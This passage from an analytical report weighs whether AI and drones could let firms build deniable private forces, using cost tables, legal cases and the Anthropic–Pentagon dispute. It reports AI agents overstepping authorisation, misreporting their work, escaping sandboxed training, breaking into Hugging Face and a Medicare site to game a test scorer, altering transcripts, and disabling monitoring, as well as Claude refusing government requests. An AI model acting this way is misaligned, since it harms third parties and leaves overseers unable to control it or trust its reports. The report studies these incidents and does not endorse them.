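In this report's terms, these companies first ask the state to deputise them and fight on their own authority only after it fails to answer, so they follow the usual order of trying to borrow force before building it. Critch and Tsimerman present the story as something to prevent, not as a prediction. In their story, AI companies automate most of their own research in 2025. In January 2026 Axios reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming at Anthropic, which is one part of that work.

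The table separates the evidence for these claims from the forecasts.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| AI could be singularly loyal to one executive or ruler | Forecast, with invented examples |
| A few people could have exclusive access to the best AI | Some evidence: by April 2025 only three companies had ever led a demanding science test for AI, and companies use models before releasing them. That the gap will become decisive is a forecast |
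| A company could secretly build an army | Forecast, based on estimates of how fast robots could multiply |
| Robotics companies could fight their governments | A story about a possible future |
| One person could direct 10 million drones | A warning about the future |

All the forecasts depend on AI much more capable than any that existed when they were written, and the forecasters disagree about when it will come. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI might surpass everyone within one or two years. Mowshowitz, who thinks Amodei plays down the dangers, put the chance that the kind of AI Amodei describes would arrive by the end of 2027 at less than 10%.

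### What a $500 drone can do

Small armed drones are already cheap. *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, an article in a newsletter from DeepLearning.AI, gives a price of $500 for drones in Ukraine and reports that Ukraine and Russia have deployed millions of drones, which commanders credit with up to 70 or 80% of casualties. At that price, a firm could buy 500 drones for $250,000, about what four of the guards in the invented example earn in a year. The price is a round number from a single source, but even at ten times that price, 500 drones would cost much less than a year's pay for 500 people.

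An exploding drone is a poor substitute for a guard, though, because it can't arrest a striker or escort a new worker through a crowd. Killing people from the air to get trains moving in 1894 or new men into Colorado's mines would have caused the companies serious trouble, since even the deaths at Ludlow caused the Rockefellers so much. The cheapest machines are therefore most useful to a firm that can kill without being punished, which in practice means a firm in a weak state or a war.

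Humanoid robots might do more of a guard's work than the drones, but at $100,000 each they cost 200 times as much. *AI-Enabled Coups* cites a rough estimate that such a robot costs $18 an hour over its working life, and that mass production could bring this below $1. A guard on $60,000 who works 2,000 hours a year costs $30 an hour. A robot that could do the same job would already be cheaper.

Robots would also reduce what a firm pays to keep a force it rarely uses. On the 345 days a year when the firm doesn't need guards, a general-purpose robot could load lorries and cover its own cost, as the robots in the Forethought scenario do before their owner switches them to making weapons. The state would then lose one of its main cost advantages over a private force.

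Haiti is the closest recent example of private military skill combined with cheap drones. In 2025 its government began using explosive drones against the gangs that control much of the capital, Port-au-Prince. Reporters have linked the campaign to a company run by Erik Prince, the founder of the American security firm Blackwater. Prince's company was working under a contract with the Haitian government. The authority to use the drones came from the state, and the company did not use them to protect a business of its own.

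Haiti is thus an example of a government hiring a firm, rather than a firm building a force for its own ends. Drones did let a very weak state attack people its police could not reach. A company in Port-au-Prince that wanted a gang driven off its land might now do better to ask the government than to buy drones.

### What stays expensive or visible

A drone force costs much more than the market price of its drones. Two governments at war bought millions of drones openly, which is partly why they are cheap. A firm that wanted a few thousand in secret would have to pay more or make them itself. A factory needs land, power and parts from suppliers, and its owner must explain what it makes. A delivery company could own thousands of drones without alarming anyone, but it could not do the same with the explosives to arm them. Most governments license the sale and storage of explosives, and better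 AI will not make them cheaper or easier to get.

A drone force also needs a base where it can charge batteries and launch and test drones. To use the force at short notice in several places, the firm needs several bases, each with stores and a radio link that works despite jamming. At MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure of $25,000 a year for each robot, running 500 would cost $12.5m a year, more than the $8m that the firm in the example pays for police. Drones break and batteries wear out, and until robots can repair other robots, the people who service them could still talk to a reporter or refuse to work.

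A drone force may be hard to detect by its size alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a drone the size of a large beetle would take up about 16 cubic centimetres. Ten billion of them, more than one for every person alive, would fill 160,000 cubic metres, which is less than the 250,000 or so that a large aircraft hangar holds. Nobody makes such a weapon, and the calculation leaves no room for chargers or shelves. But inspectors who looked for barracks and parade grounds would probably miss a force of this kind, and would probably do better to watch purchases of explosives and parts.

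States would make the same savings. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, governments replace their soldiers with many millions of drones because drones cost less and spare lives. A government can also test its machines openly and pay for them out of taxes. If force becomes ten times cheaper for everyone, a firm that could afford an army a hundredth the size of the state's can still afford only a hundredth.

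The balance could shift if small forces became much better at hurting large ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a swarm of drones currently costs far less to build and operate than to defend against, so drones may favour attackers. That would help a firm threaten a government, but it would also make the firm easier to attack, because mines, pipelines and data centres can't move. An angry government, or anyone else with a few hundred drones, could attack them cheaply.

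### An AI model that went beyond its instructions

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model was meant to carry out long, complex tasks with little human help, as a machine guard would have to. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

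Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes continued a project without asking for permission, and used outside tools when that was unsafe. One improvement was that it was less likely to give up on hard tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that Jain found it difficult to keep a model within its limits while letting it push through obstacles.

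A manager who wanted a gate cleared would face the same trade-off. A machine that stops to ask whenever something unexpected happens would be of little use in front of a crowd, while one that pushes on regardless might kill someone. Nothing in the reports suggests that the model was serving anyone except its user, but it did more than the user had allowed and then misreported it. A firm might find an overzealous machine as expensive as a disloyal one. Human guards have done their employers great harm in the same way. The soldiers who burned the tents at Ludlow did not betray the mine companies, and the soldiers whom ExxonMobil paid did not turn on its gas field.

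These tests are imperfect evidence about armed machines because the model worked on computer tasks, the published accounts leave out how often it overstepped, and OpenAI caught the problem before release. Still, Amodei told CBS News in February that AI was "nowhere near reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons and that nobody had solved its basic unpredictability. Seven months later, a leading developer had built a model that was more capable than its predecessor but in some ways less obedient, which suggests that loyalty does not automatically improve with capability.

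On 20 September another OpenAI model, which was supposed to have no internet access during training, found a gap in the restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to Mint. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours more. That delay did little harm on a company's own computers, but armed robots at a factory gate could do serious harm in that time, which is longer than most riots last.

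Copies of one model also tend to share its faults, so a mistake in one of 500 machines running the same software is likely to be in all of them. In a force of 500 human guards, if one in 50 is unreliable, the others can restrain the ten or so bad ones. Amodei warns that training methods common to the whole industry could produce the same faults in different makers' models, so buying from several makers might not fully protect a firm.

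The firm would face another difficulty if its machines were trained to obey the law. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers train AI to follow the law and not to help with coups. A machine trained this way would guard a fence but refuse to beat strikers or drive villagers off their land, which are the jobs a firm can't simply give to licensed guards. The firm would need a machine that obeyed orders even when they were illegal, and a developer that sold one would share the risk of punishment.

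### The cost example with machines

Even if these problems were solved, a private force could cost more than borrowing the police. In the strong state of the invented example, the firm's own force cost $90m a year, including $30m for pay and $10m for the risk of disloyalty. If machines cut pay to $3m and eliminated the risk of disloyalty, the force would cost $53m a year, almost all of it from the expected sanction, while borrowing the police would still cost $18m.

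The $3m is a low estimate of what the machines would cost. It allows $6,000 a year for each, or about 70 cents an hour if they are available around the clock, so it relies on the forecast that robots will cost less than $1 an hour. The table shows the effect of each saving on its own. Its last column gives the break-even yearly chance of a $1bn punishment in the strong state. If the chance is lower than that, building a force costs less than borrowing the state's.

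| Expected yearly cost, in $m (invented figures) | Strong state | Weak state | Chance of punishment must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building with human guards | 90 | 45 | Never cheaper |
| Building with loyal machines that cost as much as guards | 80 | 35 | Never cheaper |
| Building with cheap machines as disloyal as guards | 63 | 18 | 0.5% |
| Building with cheap, loyal machines | 53 | 8 | 1.5% |
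| Borrowing police | 18 | 48 | |

Low pay makes more difference than loyalty, because loyal machines that cost as much as human guards would still cost more than the police, even if the state never punished anyone. With both savings, the firm's choice in the strong state depends almost entirely on the expected punishment. Building a force costs less than using the police only if the yearly chance of punishment falls from 5% to below 1.5%. A firm might reduce the chance that far by hiding its part in an attack, if investigators could not trace the machines, or by becoming so strong that the government dared not act. The scenarios of secret armies therefore depend mainly on escaping punishment, which cheap machines make worth attempting.

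Firms come much closer to building their own force when the police refuse to help them. Building one with machines costs only $3m more than accepting the $50m stoppage, compared with $40m more for human guards. If the chance of punishment fell from 5% to below 4.7%, the machine force would cost the firm less than the stoppage. A government in a rich country that refused a company's request for police would therefore have to make sure its laws against private armies still deterred companies from building them.

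In the weak state, building a force is immediately cheaper than borrowing one, at $8m a year against $48m. The gap was only $3m with human guards. Borrowing would now match the cost of building only if the machines had an 8% chance each year of causing a $500m disaster, or if the firm had to spend another $40m a year on bases, munitions and repairs.

These totals assume that police fees stay the same, but the police could buy the same machines. If their fees also fell by nine-tenths, to $0.8m, borrowing in the strong state would cost $10.8m, and the chance of punishment would have to be below about 0.8% for building to be cheaper. In the weak state, lower fees alone would hardly help, because the main cost there comes from the police not responding. But if machines let them respond as reliably as police in the strong state, borrowing would cost $10.8m in the weak state too, only $2.8m more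 than building. A government with such a force could probably also punish private armies more severely, and if the firm's loss on being punished rose from $100m to more than $156m, borrowing would be cheaper again.

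## Whether AI would make a private force deniable

In a strong state, a force of cheap, loyal machines was worth building only if the yearly chance of punishment fell below 1.5%, so its owner would have good reason to hide or disown it. Deniability has three parts: investigators can't trace the attack to the firm, the firm can plausibly deny intending it, and the firm isn't held liable. A firm can have one without the others. If a drone burns down a union's strike office and investigators trace it to the firm, the firm may say the machine misread a harmless instruction. A court may believe that and still make the firm pay for carelessness.

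In 2026 several AI companies' own agents, programs that carry out tasks on computers with little human direction, broke into other organisations' systems. Nobody has shown that any company ordered these intrusions. The intrusions are useful evidence of how investigators trace such acts and what happens when a company says they were accidental. They can't show how a firm with a policy of attacking people through machines would behave, because it would presumably try harder to hide its involvement.

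### Tracing the Hugging Face attack

From 11 to 13 July 2026, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been giving the agents a cybersecurity test in an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

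Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days. On 16 July it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack. But SecurityBrief UK reported that the company did not know which model the agents ran on and had turned to law enforcement and outside specialists.

OpenAI did not know either. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected its own data. Two days later, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found. Hugging Face replied that it already had, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident (Willison,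 *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI announced its part in the attack the next day.

Tracing the attack to OpenAI took nine days from its start, and Hugging Face could not do it alone. It knew that machines had attacked it, but OpenAI's own investigation found the link. A company with something to hide could have dropped the subject once it heard that the credentials no longer worked. The police might still have found the source, but OpenAI admitted its role before anyone could learn whether they would.

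A company that wanted to keep quiet would also have had to manage its own records. OpenAI gave two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity, including the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The researchers concluded from these that the agents had attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it. Investigators seldom get such a detailed record from human guards. In Colorado, it took a federal commission to expose the letters in which executives described pressuring the governor. A firm with a machine force might hold a written account of every operation, which a court could demand.

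But such records have gaps. The agents altered transcripts of their own earlier actions to deceive the scorer. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* says OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. So the evidence could disappear even if no employee destroyed it, and a firm could really not know what its machines had done. METR and Redwood also looked only at 7–13 July, the period OpenAI had asked them to examine. Forlini points out that OpenAI's published account left out the exact prompt, the written instructions its staff had given the agents. In a case about whether a firm had ordered an attack, the prompt would be the closest thing to an order.

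### Twelve weeks in Australia

In the other well-documented case, the victim noticed nothing. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. A statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, blocked some of the agent's requests. The agent read non-public files after it "found a way around those blocks," in the words of Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

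OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, during a review it had begun after the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September, it told the Australian agency that runs the site. It wrote to a public mailbox where researchers usually report security flaws, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The agency took another five days to tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity specialists. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays in Canberra too.

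| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics site |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gained access | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| Victim noticed by itself | By 16 July | No |
| OpenAI found that its agents were responsible | 20 July | 11 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | About 20 July | 10 September |
| OpenAI's role became public | 21 July | 24 September |

The government heard nothing for 84 days. For the first 54, apparently nobody knew of the breach, and for the other 30 only OpenAI did. OpenAI said it spent those 30 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the government's investigation will also examine why its own systems missed the breach. If the agents had not attacked Hugging Face so conspicuously in July, OpenAI might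 never have looked for what one of them had done in June.

The damage was slight, which probably helps explain why nobody noticed. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". Acts such as reading files are the easiest to hide, and a firm might well use agents to spy on a union or a rival. An act meant to move people off a road or away from a gate is harder to hide, because it works only if those people notice it.

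Other companies have had similar accidents. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta said their models had broken into real systems during testing. The Ukrainian news site bzh.life reported that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a test in May (*ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*).

### Drones over European airports

Physical machines pose a different problem for investigators. On the evening of 22 September 2025, Copenhagen's airport closed for about four hours after reports of large drones, and Oslo's closed the same night. Over the next few days, people reported drones at several smaller Danish airports and near military bases. Munich's airport stopped flights in early October, and the airports in Brussels and Liège did the same in November.

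Danish police said a capable operator seemed to be behind the Copenhagen flights. The prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, said she could not rule out Russia, which denied involvement. But by the end of 2025 the Danish authorities had not publicly named an operator. In some of the European cases, the authorities could not confirm that there had been a drone. Witnesses at night can mistake an aircraft's lights for a drone, especially when drones are in the news.

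These events are weak evidence about private forces, since nothing suggests that a company sent the drones or that AI flew them. But they do suggest that small aircraft, or just the fear of them, can stop a large business for hours without anyone being caught. Investigators who recover a drone can examine its parts and memory chip and perhaps trace its buyer, but a drone that flies home leaves little except radar tracks and video.

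A firm would find it hard to use this anonymity for coercion, because its demands would suggest who was behind the force. If drones appear over a picket line every night, the strikers need to know that returning to work will make the drones stop, and only their employer wants them back. An anonymous force is better suited to sabotage or murder, where the attacker doesn't have to ask the victim for anything, though police can still start by investigating the people who stood to gain.

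### Pleading accident

OpenAI gave much the same excuse in both cases. It said that in Australia its models "took actions we did not intend", and after the Hugging Face attack it warned of agents that "take dangerous actions that no human directed", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

Both statements are probably true. OpenAI had nothing obvious to gain from learning how a test was scored, and it could have looked up Australian health spending lawfully. The agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, and a company staging an accident would be unlikely to target itself first.

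A mining company whose drones had driven villagers off a disputed road would find it harder to deny that it had intended this, because it had wanted the road and would now have it. To be believed, it would need records showing that it had given the drones a lawful instruction and had tried to stop them when they went beyond it. OpenAI could produce a good deal of such evidence and still faces a lawsuit from California.

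The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and does not accuse OpenAI of wanting the attack. The excuse that OpenAI lost control of its agents therefore becomes part of the accusation. ExxonMobil could say that it had never controlled the soldiers at its gas field, since they belonged to a government. OpenAI built and ran its agents, so when it says it lost control of them, it concedes that it was responsible for controlling them.

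The plea also gets weaker each time a company uses it. California's lawyers write in their complaint that OpenAI admitted to them that its agents escaped its control in tests more than 80 times. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. But a company that has recorded more than 80 losses of control can't easily call the next one a surprise. Chiquita's lawyers had similarly warned the company that a duress defense weakens with repeated use.

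An OpenAI spokesman quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* said California seems to have singled the company out over a problem that all the major AI developers have found. He may have a point about fairness, although the attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in September that he was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The argument could backfire as a defence, because if every large developer knows about a fault, each of them should have expected it.

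### What the intrusions have cost so far

By mid-November, four months after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI faced several inquiries and a large lawsuit, but apparently nobody had fined it or charged anyone with a crime over the intrusions.

US Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive on 9 September with 16 questions to answer by 1 October. He called OpenAI's decision to keep testing after signs of trouble "reckless", according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. A Democratic senator, Chris Van Hollen, separately asked OpenAI to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models. OpenAI replied that it had already investigated at length and published the results, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). An official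 of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. That inquiry reportedly began before OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack.

Fifteen states have jointly demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Australia set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed a crime and whether its laws were adequate for AI. A hearing followed on 6 October.

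California's lawsuit is the most serious of these. It makes two claims, one under the state's law against unfair business practices and one for public nuisance, which means harm to a whole community. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities.

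That penalty depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents once, the two entities would together owe $400,000. But the state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, and California courts can count such violations by the number of people misled. A million misled users would bring the total to $5bn. No court has yet ruled on either claim, and OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with the attorney general.

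The lawsuit also suggests how much an unwilling company can delay investigators. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, OpenAI was slow to hand over the details even though it had confessed within ten days. A firm that had ordered an attack would have more reason to fight each request and would know better than any investigator which records to look for.

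### Who answers for a machine

The law does not treat an AI system as a person, so nobody can sue it, fine it or put it in prison. Courts look instead for a person or company that built, sold or used it. In civil cases the victim usually tries to show that one of them was careless, or that the product was defective. A European Union directive, which applies to products sold from December 2026, counts software as a product and lets injured people claim from its maker without proving carelessness.

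At least one company has tried to avoid liability by blaming its AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger sued after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong advice about bereavement discounts. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800. The sum was small and the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but few judges are likely to be more lenient with a company whose machine has hurt someone.

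Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, that their conduct didn't cause it, or that somebody else was partly to blame. Such cases will therefore mostly be about whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm.

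A firm that bought its machines could use the last of those arguments to blame the maker. But the maker would then have a strong reason to release its own logs and show what orders the customer had given. Human mercenaries can also testify against an employer, but they risk incriminating themselves. A maker that had sold an ordinary guard robot would mainly be clearing its name.

The excuse works better in criminal law, because most serious crimes require intent, knowledge or at least recklessness. American federal law on hacking, for example, mainly punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. A company can be guilty through the acts and intentions of its employees, but a machine isn't an employee. If no employee meant the machine to break in, prosecutors may have nobody to charge.

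In March 2018, for example, a test car that Uber was operating in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber settled with members of her family within two weeks, and a year later prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The only person convicted was Rafaela Vasquez, the employee who was supposed to be watching the road. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

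Using AI would not protect an executive who had ordered an attack. Someone who gets an innocent person to commit a crime, for example by having a courier unknowingly deliver a bomb, is as guilty as if he had done it himself, and the same applies if he uses a machine. The difficulty is proving that he intended the crime. A manager might tell a fleet of drones only that the road must be open by Friday, knowing that they could open it only by force. A human captain given that order might ask what it meant, and could repeat the conversation in court.

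Research on the Hugging Face attack makes even this order riskier to give. OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and a lot of time and computing power to spend on it. Of the tasks they discussed on their improvised message board, 93% were among the hardest 22%. Now that OpenAI has published this, a manager who gives a capable machine an impossible goal has fair warning of what it may do. A prosecutor could call the order reckless, and a civil court could call the result foreseeable.

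Blaming the AI probably wouldn't save a firm from paying damages, but it might keep the firm's managers out of prison if investigators could not find an order. In the invented figures for a strong state, a machine force costs less than borrowed police if the expected sanction is below $15m a year. With the chance of punishment still at 5%, the expected sanction would fall below that if pleading accident cut the firm's loss from $1bn to less than $300m. A firm that pays damages for negligence but keeps its licences and managers might well lose less than $300m. But it could probably plead accident only once or twice, and a firm that keeps a private force usually expects to need it more often.

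## Anthropic, the Pentagon and whether AI makes state force easier to borrow

An AI company can affect how force is used without an army of its own, by selling its systems to a government that has one. In 2026 Anthropic tried to limit what the American military did with its Claude models, and the government declared the company a risk to national security. The dispute is the best recent evidence of how far a state can punish a leading AI company and how much the state needs such a company.

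### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200m. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines select and attack people without a human decision.

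That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put such a clause into every Pentagon AI contract.

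In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each limit. On weapons, he gave the same reason as in his CBS News interview, that current AI was too unreliable. He objected to mass surveillance because the law had fallen behind. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

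The Pentagon's main reason was that elected leaders and their officers, not a supplier, should decide how to fight. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for any exception to its limits. Officials also feared that Claude might refuse a task during an operation and get people killed, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute argued that a company may decline the government's business, but that the Pentagon can't depend on a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses.

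Two incidents fed these fears. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Then an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

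Anthropic had a stronger case on weapons than on surveillance. A manufacturer usually knows best when its product will fail, and can say so without claiming authority over the military. Officials who answer to voters have a better claim than a company to decide what surveillance a democracy should allow, because that is a political question. But no government has a right to a particular company's help, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

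### Threats, a ban and a replacement

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive military systems. According to Amodei, the government had never before applied that label to an American company. Alternatively, Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

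Amodei called the threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as essential. They are consistent if officials thought Claude was essential but Anthropic was unreliable. But a government that feared sabotage would be unlikely to force the company it suspected to remain its supplier.

President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade anyone who did business with the military to have any commercial dealings with the company. He signed the formal finding on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here," referring to the contract they were still negotiating.

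OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei called the agreement's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to employees that reached the press. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If that is right, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI much like the ones it was punishing Anthropic for. The difference may lie in the wording, because a clause that forbids only what the law already forbids places no new limits on the Pentagon.

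### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon used two laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged each in a different court. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the courts reached different results largely because the laws define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
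| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position at the start of December | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government had by then largely dropped its claim that the company could tamper with Claude inside military systems. She also cited Michael's friendly email and the government's continuing talks with Anthropic about a newer model as evidence that officials didn't fear sabotage.

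In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that the second law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product's operation, and that Anthropic does this whenever it trains Claude to refuse a task. He had no doubt that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", but thought intentions didn't matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the law as requiring malice. The majority also rejected the free-speech claim. According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority thought the penalty came from the company's refusal to accept contract terms.

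On Katsas's reading, almost any AI company could be a risk, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. Seventeen former national security officials warned the court that it was letting governments "punish any company that falls out of favor", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They added that companies would stop building safeguards if the Pentagon could designate them a risk over any safeguard it disliked.

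On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by the start of December.

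### What the punishment cost, and what the Pentagon still wanted

The Pentagon's own business was the smallest part of what Anthropic stood to lose. The agreement was worth at most $100m a year, but the company told Judge Lin that the measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times as much. More than 100 corporate customers asked what the ban meant for them. The government's power came mainly from its thousands of contractors, which would have had to choose between Anthropic and the military.

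Courts took much of that power away. On 26 March, a month after the announcement, Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court, and the designation that survived covers only work for the Pentagon. Anthropic went public on 19 November at a value of almost $2tn, and its shares closed the first day 17% above the offer price. They fell back the next morning, when Michael said on television that the company was "definitely" still a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

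If a government will do this to a company over two clauses in a contract, it would presumably do far more to one that raised a private army. The dispute therefore gives little support to the idea that AI companies are already too powerful for the state to control. But the Russian government had held back against Prigozhin because he was useful, and parts of the American government also found Anthropic too useful to give up.

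The Pentagon used Anthropic's models in its war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed. It had ordered staff to remove them within 180 days, or by about 1 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that on 11 September the Pentagon was still moving its classified work to other suppliers and hoped to finish by October. By late November, Michael said the Pentagon did not use Claude for war or supply-chain work. Replacing a supplier it considered dangerous had taken the Pentagon more than half a year, even though competitors were willing to take over the work.

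The government was even slower to give up Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Michael called it "a separate national security moment". In April, within weeks of the ban, the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly deploying it. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported on 1 December that approved public-sector security teams could now use Mythos 5.2 on a cloud service reserved for American government work. Some organisations in an earlier trial reported at least 129,000 confirmed flaws in four months, though Anthropic has not published how serious they were or how many have been fixed.

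Officials replaced Claude where rivals sold something similar, but accommodated Anthropic where it seemed to be ahead. This suggests that an AI company's leverage over a government depends less on how widely the government uses its products than on how far the company leads its closest rival.

Smaller states have less choice. On 27 November Poland agreed to pay about $300m over five years for Maven, software from the American company Palantir that helps armies analyse battlefields and identify targets. Poland's defence minister said no European company could match it and that his country would keep the servers, the data and "all the keys". Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* objects that owning the servers doesn't settle who writes and updates the software, or what Poland would do if it wanted to leave after three years.

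### If only one supplier is good enough

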